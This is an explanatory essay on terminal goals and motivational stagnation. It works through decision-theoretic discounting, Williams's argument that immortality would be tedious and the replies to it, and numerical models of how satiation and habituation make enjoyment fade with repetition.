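# Choosing Terminal Goals for the Long Run: Pleasure, Knowledge and the Risk of Stagnation

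## What terminal goals are, and how a goal can stop moving an agent

A terminal goal, or final end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it serves another goal. For example, a woman walks to the shop for flour and tomatoes to make pizza, which she wants because she enjoys eating it. The walk and the flour usually matter to her only as means to that enjoyment, and she could probably name no further purpose that the enjoyment serves. The agents in this subject include people like her, imagined people who never die, and the idealised decision-makers of economics and computer science.

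Unlimited pleasure and total knowledge are the two standard candidates for terminal goals that seem as good as a goal can be. Both are maximal goals, meaning that the agent wants as much as possible of one good. An agent that pursued such a goal for a very long time might grow bored, stop developing or lose all reason to act. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually use up a person's reasons for continuing it. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) raises a similar worry about a whole civilisation in which machines have made human labour obsolete. People there live in "post-instrumentality", a condition in which they no longer need to make an effort. Much of what people do on an ordinary day, such as walking to the shop, is instrumental, so in that condition terminal goals would have to supply nearly all the reasons for doing anything.

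### Utility, horizons and discounting

Decision theory expresses these ideas in numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes outcomes, which are the objects of non-instrumental preference, from acts, which an agent prefers for the outcomes they may bring. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history, and the agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. Suppose pizza has a utility of 20 for the woman, pasta 17 and going hungry 0, and her oven fails one evening in ten. Baking a pizza then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, which is higher than the certain 17 from pasta. If the oven failed one evening in five, the figure would be 16 and she should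 boil the pasta.

An agent can have very high utility, in the sense used here, without enjoying anything. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used the word to mean pleasure, but contemporary decision theorists typically mean only that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number.

The woman eats dinner every evening, so she also needs a way to compare sequences of meals. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use the case of a diner who chooses pizza or pasta each night, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same food twice in a row. Suppose pizza is worth 20 points and pasta 17, and a repeated dish loses 2. On the evening after a pizza, a diner who considers only tonight compares 18 for pizza with 17 for pasta, and so picks pizza every night. A diner who counts two evenings compares 18 + 18 = 36 for pizza twice with 17 + 20 = 37 for pasta then pizza, and has pasta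 tonight. An agent's horizon is how far into the future it counts the results of its actions, which is one evening for the first diner and two for the second.

An agent can also give rewards less weight the later they arrive. It multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each period of delay, so a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … today. With the dinner numbers, alternating pizza and pasta beats nightly pizza whenever γ is above one half. One justification Lattimore and Hutter give for this geometric discounting is that an agent should weigh the future this way if it has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards.

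An agent that discounts the future has a limited horizon in practice, even if it never ignores the future entirely. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for learning agents, defines the effective horizon as how far ahead an agent must look to capture a chosen share of the available return. If every dinner is equally good and γ is 0.9, the first 29 evenings hold 95 per cent of the discounted total. If γ is 0.99, it takes 299 evenings to reach that share. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for any effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, so no setting is right for every purpose. People may lengthen their horizons as they age. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* guesses that someone aged k rarely plans more than about k years ahead.

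### Boredom and stagnation

*The Unengaged Mind*, a psychological paper on how to define boredom, describes it as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) treats it as a signal that a person's mental engagement has drifted outside the range the person wants. On this account, an agent can be bored only if it has expectations about engagement, monitors how engaged it is, and compares the two.

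Motivational stagnation is a lasting state in which an agent's goals no longer lead it to do or learn anything new. This definition describes behaviour and leaves open how the agent feels, or whether it feels anything. A simple maximiser with no expectations about its own engagement can stagnate even if Danckert and Elpidorou are right that it cannot be bored.

People can also become inert without being bored. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a once energetic man with a tumour pressing on his basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start action. He spent whole days in bed "yet felt neither boredom nor impatience", and his wife said he would have starved without her. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a man of 26 who developed the same syndrome after a cardiac arrest. He did not speak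 or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. He did not complain of this, and when the doctors asked, he reported complete mental emptiness. Both cases involve brain damage, so they show that a person can be inert without being bored, but they are not evidence that getting everything one wanted would have the same effect.

A compulsive gambler at a slot machine is stuck in a different way, because she is absorbed. *Understanding gambling addiction*, from MIT News, describes anthropologist Natasha Schull's research on machine gamblers in Las Vegas. One of them, Mollie, said she played to stay in "that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win, and sometimes played in two-day binges. Money had become an instrumental goal for her because it bought more time at the machine, though outsiders take it to be the gambler's terminal goal. Researchers at the University of British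 Columbia tested the idea that such immersion offers an escape from stress, low mood and boredom, and found that players who feel they enter a trance are more likely to have gambling problems.

Boredom without stagnation is more familiar. Danckert and Elpidorou observe that a student may be bored by a demanding course in which nearly everything is new. If she wants the degree, she will keep learning the material anyway. They also describe an experiment in which people had to sit with only their thoughts, either in an empty room or in one with a half-finished Lego puzzle and other diversions they were not allowed to touch. The people with the puzzle reported more boredom. Many participants in both rooms broke the rules by playing with the forbidden objects or getting up and pacing. This restless boredom is nearly the opposite of Mr. M's condition, and *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, a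 review of the clinical literature, also distinguishes boredom from apathy by its restlessness and active dissatisfaction.

A person can be both bored and stuck. In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman contrasts temporary boredom with "insurmountable boredom". Someone who watches a favourite film five times in a row will probably enjoy it again in a few months, whereas someone with insurmountable boredom has exhausted everything in the film that she would find worth her attention. A person who had reached that point with every pursuit open to her would be both bored and stuck, and this is the case critics of immortality have in mind.

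### Repetition, indifference and postponement

An agent can stagnate by repeating one best action for ever. The diner who looks only one evening ahead orders pizza every time. The diner who looks two evenings ahead alternates between pizza and pasta, but she too has stopped trying new dishes. Computer scientists call using the best known option exploitation, and trying options to learn about them exploration; both diners only exploit. More intelligence would not necessarily lead them to explore. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and one of his examples is an artificial agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi.

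Whether the pi calculator has stagnated depends on how finely we describe what it does, since it keeps producing digits that are new to it by repeating the same activity. The same uncertainty applies to a civilisation that has finished developing. Bostrom compares life there to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules, and warns against picturing it as tedious and monotonous, in a passage from *Deep Utopia* quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

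Indifference is a different condition, in which an agent's options tie for best. Suppose a seasoning makes every meal worth exactly 20 to the diner, including repeats. All meals then tie. Expected utility theory permits any act that ties for best, and Lattimore and Hutter let their agents settle ties by an arbitrary rule, so she may still vary her dinners or eat whatever is nearest, but her goal doesn't affect the choice. An agent that can set its own reward to the maximum might become indifferent in this way, and so might an agent that wants only knowledge and has learned all it can. An infinite future can also create ties because, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out, changing a finite number of terms does not alter an infinite average. A diner who cared only about her average dinner over eternity would therefore be indifferent to a century of bad ones.

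Exact ties between options are easily broken, though. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking the count instead of becoming indifferent to what it does next. A little doubt about the count remains, each check reduces that doubt slightly, and nothing else the agent could do is worth more.

The diner can also stagnate by putting something off. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a 1983 paper by the philosopher John Pollock about EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. If she has a bottle in her cellar, it will always be better the next evening, and if she always waits for that reason, she never drinks it. She isn't indifferent, since each evening she clearly prefers to wait.

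How an agent weighs future rewards can determine whether it ever acts on its goal. Lattimore and Hutter describe two agents that can take a reward now or wait while it grows towards a limit of 1. The first agent considers only the present step and the next. It plans to wait once and then collect 2/3, but at the next step it sees that a slightly larger reward is one step away, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. The second agent discounts geometrically and eventually takes the reward. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports procrastination in a software agent that used hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls steeply over the first few periods of delay and then more slowly.

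### Three questions to keep apart

Whether an agent would stagnate depends on its utility function, time horizon and options, and in a person also on psychology. We can often predict this without approving of the agent's goal. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future experiences except those that fall on a Tuesday. We can predict that he will book a painful operation for a Tuesday, even if philosophers dispute whether he is irrational.

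Even if the prediction is right, stagnation may not be bad for the agent. That depends on what makes a life go well. A woman who eats pizza every night until she dies has stagnated in her choice of dinner, but few people would pity her. One of Schull's gamblers, however, described the machine as a vacuum cleaner that sucked the life out of her. Even an agent that never got bored might be badly off. Discussing *Deep Utopia*, Astral Codex Ten accepts that technology could guarantee bliss and even a sense of meaning, but still worries that the happy feelings might be "objectively wrong and contemptible".

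Standard decision theory gives limited help in deciding whether to choose a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the theory is a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. A goal can be bad for the agent and still worth choosing; a parent can coherently prefer dying to losing a child. Uncertainty also complicates the choice. Gorman accepts that some people might live for ever without insurmountable boredom, but argues that nobody can be confident of being one of them, so nobody should be confident about taking or refusing an elixir of immortality.

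### Which processes lead to which form

Repetition results when an agent has settled which option is best and that option stays as rewarding each time. Satiation, a temporary drop in enjoyment after recent consumption, works against repetition, but often only by making the agent rotate among a few favourites, as the 2-point penalty did at dinner. Indifference can arise when an agent raises every option to the maximum, has nothing left to learn, or has finished a goal and has no other. Habituation, a rise in the level an agent is used to, may contribute to indifference by leaving no available option that feels like an improvement. Postponement requires a reward that grows with waiting, and either a goal with no maximum or a way of counting time that makes the agent keep revising its plans.

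## Whether an endless life would run out of reasons to continue

Bernard Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would become permanently indifferent to what happened next. He made the argument in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos case*, using the example of Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, the court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tries out an elixir of life on her. By the time of the play she is 342 years old and, by Williams's reckoning, has been 42 for 300 years. She is a celebrated singer but no longer cares whether she sings or keeps silent. She could take the elixir again and live another 300 years, but she refuses it and dies.

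### Categorical desires

Williams explains Elina's refusal by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has only on the assumption that she will be alive. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. Such a desire gives nobody a reason to reach ninety. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to go on living, because she wants to live in order to fulfil it. Williams arrives at the idea by imagining someone who considers suicide because he expects something terrible to happen. If he decides to go on living, some desire must have moved him, and it can't be a conditional one, because whether he will be alive is what he is deciding.

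The usual examples of categorical desires are projects. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, mentions fighting for justice and finishing a book, and counts the desire for a fine meal as conditional. So a terminal goal doesn't have to be a categorical desire. The woman who makes pizza wants the enjoyment for its own sake, but she may want it only because she expects to be alive and hungry this evening. Following the philosopher Connie Rosati, Mitchell-Yellin also notes that people can have either kind of desire for the same thing. One writer might want to finish her book only if she is going to be alive anyway, while another might stay alive to finish it.

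Losing a single categorical desire is rarely a disaster. Williams thinks most people have a network of projects, and that life loses its meaning for them only when they lose most of it. He doubts that a bare desire to stay alive could replace these projects, because someone deciding whether to go on living needs something to live for.

With this distinction in place, his argument runs roughly as follows:

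1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. Over an endless life, her character will either stay much the same or change.
3. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that makes sense to someone like her. She will run out of categorical desires and become permanently bored.
4. If her character changes so much that she acquires quite different desires, the later life holds nothing that she hopes for now, and it may not be her life at all.
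5. She therefore has no good reason to want an endless life.

### Whether people can outgrow their desires

The claim about changing characters is hard to reconcile with ordinary lives. People change a great deal between twenty and eighty, and as Mitchell-Yellin observes, we don't usually conclude that the old person is somebody else. Aaron Smuts, whose objection Gorman discusses, argues that Williams overlooks lives in which new categorical desires gradually replace old ones. A woman might take up the violin at twenty, start composing at fifty because of the violin, and give up playing at ninety but continue to compose. She would have none of the desires she began with, but she would always have had something she cared about.

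Mitchell-Yellin describes a study in which Strohminger and Nichols asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance again after forty years. Respondents were more likely to call the acquaintance a different person if he had lost his sense of right and wrong than if his memory, personality or preferences had changed. So most people would presumably accept that a friend could survive a change of career. Nichols has since clarified that these judgements concern how similar someone is to their earlier self, not necessarily whether they are literally the same person, so the study can't settle whether a woman would still exist after all her desires had changed.

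Gorman thinks Smuts has refuted a claim Williams didn't need. On Gorman's reading, Williams accepts that people can acquire new categorical desires but thinks each person can acquire only a limited number. Anyone is free to take up Japanese, tennis or oil painting, but may not be able to care about it. What a person can come to care about depends on what she has cared about so far. Williams himself wrote that a future beyond someone's present interests might still interest him if he could see the series of changes leading to it. Gorman worries that after thousands of years a person may reach a point from which no further steps lead to anything she could care about.

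An immortal couldn't escape boredom by taking up a hobby simply to prevent it. Gorman compares her interest in such a hobby to a passenger's interest in finding her seat on a plane to London, which she has only because she wants to get to London. Likewise, someone who studies beetles only to have something to live for has not yet found anything to live for. Williams had argued, in his criticism of utilitarianism, that a man who drops his own projects whenever a calculation favours other people's becomes alienated from his own actions. Gorman suggests that an immortal who chose her interests by calculation would be similarly alienated from them.

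If a person can have only a limited number of absorbing projects, and each project eventually ends, she will run out. Someone with 10,000 possible projects lasting fifty years each would finish the last one after 500,000 years. Williams can't reach this result just by ruling out projects that clash with a person's character because, as Gorman points out, removing finitely many options from an infinite number leaves infinitely many. Williams needs human psychology to impose a much tighter limit. Gorman quotes remarks suggesting that Williams believed in such a limit, but they aren't evidence that it exists, and nobody has lived long enough to test it.

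The argument also applies to very long mortal lives, a point made by Samuel Scheffler and discussed by John Danaher in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A limited pool of desires runs out after a finite time, so a mortal who lived for a million years would be as badly off as an immortal of the same age. Elina herself is mortal, since she needs a new dose every 300 years. Williams's reasoning also doesn't make it good to die at eighty if a person's projects would have lasted her for several thousand years. The longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated in 2010 that someone immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident, and many such people might die with plenty left to do.

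### Whether a constant character must end in boredom

Williams says that only something that made boredom unthinkable would be good enough for eternity. Fischer, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), asks why an endless life should have to meet this standard when an ordinary life can be good despite some boredom. Hunter Steele, quoted in Burley's *Immortality and boredom* (2008), had made a similar objection earlier. He was convinced that a reasonably happy man would gladly accept an endless life if the proportion of time he spent bored did not increase.

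Williams fears insurmountable boredom with everything, and these replies are decisive only against a fear of occasional boredom. Taking up gardening can help a collector who has lost interest only in coins, but not someone who has lost interest in everything.

Gorman explains how an activity could lose its interest for good. It holds a person's attention when it has features that she can think about, remember or assess, and she can use up these features. A mathematician who has had enough after seven hours still thinks the same of mathematics, and after a rest she will usually find that it has more such features, which she had overlooked. Timothy Chappell asked whether hearing the same opera with a different cast counts as repetition. In Gorman's view, it does if the new cast gives that particular listener nothing new to respond to.

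Fischer's main reply to Williams is that some pleasures don't wear out. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which a person has no wish to repeat, from repeatable ones. Running a marathon to prove that one can do it may be self-exhausting, since one proof is enough. Good food, music and sex are repeatable. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a philosophy blog, summarises Fischer as objecting that Williams treats every pleasure as self-exhausting. Fischer accepts that repeatable pleasures need spacing. Few people would want to hear the same opera every night. Researchers can model how long the gaps should be, but Fischer needs only to show that a varied, well-spaced mixture would not become boring.

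Williams could reply that a good meal is usually the object of a conditional desire, so enjoying it doesn't give anyone a reason to live. But whether a desire is conditional depends on the person. Derek Parfit told the philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Gorman cites, that he never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro*. If someone would stay alive to hear *Figaro* again, her desire to hear it is categorical.

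Gorman raises a different objection, that people become bored from a lack of interest rather than a lack of pleasure. A repeatable pleasure would then protect someone from boredom only if it kept her interested. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin had accused Williams's supporters of imagining a person's projects as the books in a large but finite library. Gorman thinks the comparison is good, because a person's character limits which projects she can care about. She therefore needs at least one that is both endless and absorbing.

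Lives of ordinary length provide little evidence on this point. Someone who hears *Figaro* twice a year for sixty years will hear it 120 times, and her delight at the last performance is a poor guide to how she would feel at the ten-thousandth. But it does show that a pleasure can survive many repetitions, so Williams can't simply assume that all pleasures wear out. The podcast Mortality Matters finds a stronger idea in Fischer's discussion, that repetition never uses up intrinsic value. Even if that is correct, a person may lose her ability to respond to something that has kept its value. Cheshire Calhoun, whom Mitchell-Yellin quotes, thinks that people rarely if ever have an inexhaustible capacity to do something with the value they find.

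Gorman defends much of Williams's argument but rejects his claim that every categorical desire must run out. A painter may want to paint her best picture yet, and each success sets a new standard to beat. Someone else may want to do one good deed a day, and people's changing needs will keep giving her different things to do. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and reports that other philosophers think the desires for love and friendship are inexhaustible.

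Some of these examples are weaker than others. If each of the painter's improvements were half the size of the last, she would keep improving for ever, but eventually nobody would be able to see the difference. Gorman sees no reason to expect the painter's progress to level off, though we have no evidence that it wouldn't. Mortality Matters accepts that some projects have no end but argues that Fischer overestimates how many there are, since people with unlimited time would finish far more projects than we do. The number of endless projects matters to someone wondering about her own prospects, but it matters less to Williams's claim about human beings in general, because one person with one endlessly absorbing project would be a counterexample.

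### Forgetting and starting again

A person might also recover desires that had run out. Bruckner (2012), in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, points out that people forget, so an immortal could enjoy things she had done long ago as if they were new. Even if she remembered them, desires often return after a rest, and an eternal life allows a rest of any length. Bruckner also expects people to keep inventing new careers and pastimes.

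In a story that Burley examines, Jeremy Wisnewski imagines an immortal who wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After almost a million years he succeeds and, with no other categorical desire left, sinks into boredom. A few hundred years later, someone invents a new instrument, which revives the immortal's desire. Wisnewski infers that a person can run out of categorical desires without permanently losing his reasons to live.

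How attractive this life is depends on how long the musician has to wait for a new instrument. If one appears every 300 years and he needs 50 years to master it, he would spend five-sixths of his time bored, which is much worse than the bargain Steele's happy man would accept.

Burley doubts that the musician would find even his successes satisfying. A basketball player an inch taller than his rivals can be proud of becoming the league's top scorer, but Gulliver can't take much pride in beating the Lilliputians in a race he could win by walking briskly. Burley thinks the musician is closer to Gulliver, because he has had a million years to practise and his mortal rivals have had a few decades. This objection succeeds only because the musician wants to be better than mortals. Burley grants that mastering an instrument can be satisfying for its own sake, and if everyone were immortal, the unfair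 advantage would disappear.

Gorman's objection applies even to a musician who has no interest in competing. The new instruments would have to be different in ways that he found interesting. A guitar with twice as many strings might demand new skills, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably wouldn't, and an endless supply of instruments could consist mostly of such trumpets. Burley finds a similar problem in Wisnewski's other example, an immortal who wants to experience every possible bodily pleasure and whose interest revives when people invent film, video and virtual reality. These inventions may only produce familiar pleasures in new ways.

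Forgetting could give an immortal reasons to continue even if nobody invented anything new. Gorman accepts that after a thousand years away from the piano, an immortal might happily learn it again. But memory is selective, and she might remember exactly those aspects that had once interested her. Even if she had forgotten the piano completely, an astute immortal could work out that she had probably played it before. Some people would then find their lessons futile, while others wouldn't mind.

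Someone who forgot enough to make everything fresh might no longer be the same person. Bruckner responds that a person could forget that much and keep their identity. Forgetting would still be a strange remedy for stagnation. If a woman learned the piano from scratch every thousand years, it would seem new to her each time, but in 10,000 years she would have learned the same thing ten times.

### Outliving what one values

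Mitchell-Yellin argues that Williams and most of his critics have paid too much attention to desires. Williams appears to think that a person remains the same person over time because she keeps some of her categorical desires. If Elina has lost all of hers, he should conclude that she no longer exists and so can't be bored. If she still has them but no longer feels attached to them or moved by them, we need something other than desire to explain what the attachment was. Mitchell-Yellin suggests that a person identifies with a desire when she values its object.

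Valuing something, in this sense, means being disposed to think it good, to care how it fares, to see reasons for caring, and to want to protect or promote it. Unlike desire, valuing can sensibly continue after a person gets what they wanted. Once a man has the watch he wanted, it makes no sense for him to go on wanting it, but he can still value it and may never finish looking after it. Someone who lives to finish a single book may lose her purpose when she succeeds. She is less likely to run out of things to do if she lives to look after her family or her city.

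Mitchell-Yellin admits that there are exceptions. If a trustworthy oracle told the man that his watch would be safe for ever, he would no longer have to stay alive to protect it. Calhoun's point about limited capacities raises a more general difficulty, because the man might still have the watch when he lost the capacity to care about it. Mitchell-Yellin replies with examples of people who care about something all their lives, such as a Red Sox fan who still agonises over defeats, or a woman in her eighties who holds her husband's hand as he dies. People can also go on valuing something while they are too busy to show it. A father putting his children to bed may not mind a new scratch on his watch, but he will be frantic when he sees it about to go out with the recycling. Like the evidence about *Figaro*, these cases come from ordinary lifetimes, and Mitchell-Yellin concedes that it is unclear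 how far they apply to an endless one.

According to Mitchell-Yellin, the greater danger is that the things a person values will cease to exist. She can want something that doesn't exist yet and work to create it, but she can't maintain a relationship with someone who has died. An immortal among mortals would outlive all her friends and partners and see landscapes, works of art and whole careers disappear. Wisnewski's musician would face the same problem because, as Burley notes, his ambition makes sense only while a musical culture survives.

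These losses would leave her without reasons to live only if she couldn't come to value other people and places, and Gorman's doubts about acquiring new interests apply here too. The practical advice is different, though. She should look for projects with more variety if she fears losing interest in things, but if she fears outliving them, she should protect the things she values or choose ones that are likely to last.

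### Whether anyone could safely choose to live for ever

Williams's claim that everyone would eventually become bored is probably too strong. It requires every possible categorical desire to run out in every possible human being, but he supports it with one fictional example and some general reflections on human character. Rosati and Gorman both conclude that the outcome would depend on the individual's psychology. Burley mentions Adrian Moore's suggestion that even philosophers' answers may be a matter of temperament, and proposes in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) that neither side has firm grounds for its claims.

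Gorman's own claim, that nobody can safely bet on escaping boredom, is harder to refute. To enjoy an endless life, a person would need either a desire that stayed interesting for ever or the ability to repeat forgotten projects without finding the repetition futile. Parfit's love of *Figaro* was based on only a few decades of listening, and a person could find out whether she met either condition only by living far longer than anyone has.

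Gorman presents the choice as a bet. An endless, absorbing life has infinite value, an endless, boring one has infinite negative value, and an ordinary life without the elixir is worth 100. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of staying absorbed. The expected utility of taking the elixir is 0.9 × ∞ + 0.1 × (−∞), which is undefined, and it would still be undefined if she were 99.9 per cent sure. Gorman concludes that she should be very cautious about choosing immortality. But an undefined value is neither higher nor lower than 100, so the calculation alone gives her no reason to refuse the elixir either.

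She would get a definite answer if she discounted the future. Suppose each absorbing year is worth 1, each boring year is worth −1, and the discount factor is 0.99 per year. Eighty absorbing years are then worth about 55, while a thousand absorbing years followed by an eternity of boredom are worth about 99.99, because the boredom comes too late to make much difference. She would therefore take the elixir even if she knew it would end in eternal boredom. But Lattimore and Hutter justified discounting at a constant rate on the grounds that an agent might die at any step, which doesn't apply to someone who can't die.

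The infinite loss in Gorman's bet also depends on having no way to end the life. Burley borrows from Steele a distinction between a life that cannot end and one that could go on forever but might also stop. Elina's life was closer to the second kind, since she could refuse the next dose. With the same values for absorbing and boring years but no discounting, someone who took the elixir in 300-year doses could lose at most 300 from any one dose. Before each dose she would have to predict only the next 300 years, and she could use all her previous years as evidence.

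## How enjoyment fades and recovers with repetition

Fischer's repeatable pleasures need gaps between them, so his argument depends partly on how quickly enjoyment fades and how well it recovers. The standard economic model of choice over time, discounted utility, can't represent either process. It values a stream of consumption as

v(x₁) + δv(x₂) + δ²v(x₃) + …

Here xₜ is the amount a person consumes in period t, v(xₜ) is her enjoyment of that amount, and δ is the discount factor (γ in the earlier examples). Utility in this section means enjoyment, as it did for Bentham. In this model, her enjoyment in each period depends only on what she consumes in that period, so the woman who likes pizza would enjoy tonight's just as much if she had also eaten it on each of the last 10,000 evenings. Discounting makes a distant pizza matter less to her today but doesn't change how much she will enjoy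 eating it. Even Lattimore and Hutter's 2-point penalty for a repeated dish doesn't fit this formula, because the penalty depends on the previous evening's dinner.

*Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) adds two quantities that carry over from one period to the next. The satiation level rises when a person consumes a good and fades when she stops. The habituation level is the amount she is used to consuming.

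### Satiation

With satiation alone, enjoyment in period t is

v(yₜ + xₜ) − v(yₜ), where yₜ₊₁ = γ(yₜ + xₜ).

The satiation level yₜ is what remains of past consumption at the start of the period. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share that remains one period later. Tonight's enjoyment is therefore only what tonight's pizza adds to what remains of earlier ones. It falls with repetition if v is concave, meaning each extra unit adds less than the one before.

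Suppose v is the square root, γ is 0.5, and the woman eats one pizza every evening. The first pizza gives her √1 − √0 = 1. Half of the satiation from it remains the next evening, so the second gives √1.5 − √0.5, or about 0.52. The third gives 0.46 and the fourth 0.43. Her satiation level before each pizza approaches 1, where it stays because half of 1 + 1 is 1, and her enjoyment settles at √2 − 1, or about 0.41. She would enjoy the ten-thousandth pizza about as much as the tenth. If γ were 0.9, her enjoyment would settle at about 0.16, but satiation alone never reduces enjoyment to zero as long as some of it wears off each period and v keeps rising.

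If she has pizza only every third evening, her satiation level halves three times between pizzas. It settles at 1/7 just before each pizza, because eating raises it to 8/7 and three halvings bring it back to 1/7. Each pizza then gives √(8/7) − √(1/7), or about 0.69.

This helps her only if she has something else to eat in between. Over three evenings, one pizza gives her 0.69 units of enjoyment and three give her 1.24. But if she rotates three equally good dishes, each with its own satiation level, she gets 0.69 every evening. She would enjoy the rotation more than nightly pizza even if the other two dishes were only 40 per cent as enjoyable.

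Each added dish raises her enjoyment by less than the one before. Two dishes give her 0.58 an evening, three give 0.69, seven give 0.92 and ten give 0.97, and no number of dishes can give more than 1. This supports Fischer, because a modest repertoire would keep her enjoyment close to its maximum forever. It also means satiation gives her hardly any reason to look for an eleventh dish.

The calculation assumes that eating one dish doesn't reduce her enjoyment of the others. This is often false for goods of the same kind. In the experiments in *Changing the Tune*, listeners' liking fell after they had heard many pieces of music that expressed the same emotion, even though they never heard the same piece twice. If the dishes were three pizzas with different toppings, much of the satiation from one would probably carry over to the others, and her enjoyment would be closer to 0.41 than to 0.69.

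### Habituation

With habituation alone, which Baucells and Sarin model in the same way as an earlier economist, Wathieu, enjoyment in period t is

v(xₜ − rₜ), where rₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + (1 − α)rₜ.

Here rₜ is the habituation level, not a reward, and α is how fast it moves towards what the person has just consumed. If α is 0.1, it closes a tenth of the gap each period. A person who gets exactly what she is used to feels neutral, and one who gets less feels dissatisfied. For example, someone whose income rises gets used to better hotels, and eventually the old ones disappoint her.

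A constant amount of any good then gives less and less enjoyment, approaching zero. Someone who starts from a habituation level of 0 and receives one unit every period is 1 above her habitual level at first, then 1 − α, then (1 − α)², and so on. If α is 0.1 and enjoyment is again the square root of this difference, her enjoyment is 1 in the first period, 0.59 in the 11th, 0.07 in the 51st and 0.005 in the 101st. Receiving 100 units every period would multiply these figures by ten, but they would still shrink towards zero. Over an infinite life, the enjoyment from one unit per period adds up to only about 19.5, a total that the woman who only satiates on pizza passes on her 46th evening.

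To keep her enjoyment steady, she must always consume a fixed amount c above her habituation level. Doing so raises that level by αc each period, so her consumption must also rise by αc each period, forever. With c at 1 and α at 0.1, she needs 1 unit, then 1.1, then 1.2, and 101 after a thousand periods. She can't keep this up if her consumption is limited. With a limit of 10 units per period, she reaches it in the 91st period, and her enjoyment then fades as before. If she settles for staying only 0.1 above her habituation level, she can continue until the 991st period, but her enjoyment is just 0.32 in each.

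She can do better by going without from time to time. Baucells and Sarin's numerical examples value a gain at its square root and count a loss 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Suppose she is used to 8.1 units. She has 9.1 on the first evening, 0.1 more each evening until she reaches 9.9 on the ninth, and nothing on the tenth. Each of the first nine evenings gives her one unit more than she is used to by then, which adds 1 to her total. The tenth gives her nine units less, which takes away 2.25 × √9 = 6.75 and leaves her 2.25 ahead. Her habituation level is then back at 8.1, so she can repeat the cycle for ever without exceeding the ceiling. This works only because the square root makes one large loss count for less than nine small ones. If going without nine units hurt nine times as much as going without one, the tenth evening would take away 20.25, and she would do better not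 to skip it.

Baucells and Sarin think people get used to some things faster than others. They expect α to be small for food, shelter, clothing, sleep and social relationships, so these can keep giving enjoyment throughout life if the person avoids satiation. They quote Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits everyone's desire for food, whereas the desire for fine buildings, dress and furniture seems to have no limit. On this view, the woman would satiate on her pizzas and habituate to her new kitchen. The classification is plausible, but Baucells and Sarin do not measure α for any of these goods.

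### Both processes together

In the combined model, enjoyment in period t is

v(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ) − v(yₜ), where yₜ₊₁ = γ(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ),

and rₜ changes as before. Only consumption above the habitual level adds to satiation, so someone used to classical music can listen to it all day while a beginner soon has enough. Setting α to 0 gives the satiation model, setting γ to 0 gives the habituation model, and setting both to 0 gives discounted utility. The table compares them for someone who consumes one unit every period, with the square root for v and a value of 0.5 for whichever of α and γ is in use.

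| Model | Enjoyment of the second unit | Enjoyment in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Satiation | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Habituation | 0.71 | 0 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0 |

A person who goes without something she is used to can also build up a negative satiation level, which Baucells and Sarin interpret as craving. One unit that takes her from −1 to 0 is worth 2.25, instead of the usual 1. This is why a hot shower is so good after a long walk in the cold. In one of their examples, a person has 100 units to consume and wants the most intense single experience. If she saves everything for the last period, her enjoyment in that period is 10. If she consumes 26 units five periods earlier, which gives her a taste for the good, and then abstains until the last period, the remaining 74 units give her 12.

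Habituation also changes how much variety a person should want. Baucells and Sarin consider someone who chooses one of three equally good things each period, with the satiation parameter γ set at 0.2. If the habituation rate α is 0.01 or less, she should rotate all three. If α is 0.05, she should alternate between any two and never choose the third. If α is 0.1 or more, she should choose one and stay with it, because getting used to the others would only make her miss them. So an agent that plans its whole life perfectly may still decide to do one thing for ever, and an early accident may determine which. Baucells and Sarin suggest that people's favourite sports and cuisines may arise this way.

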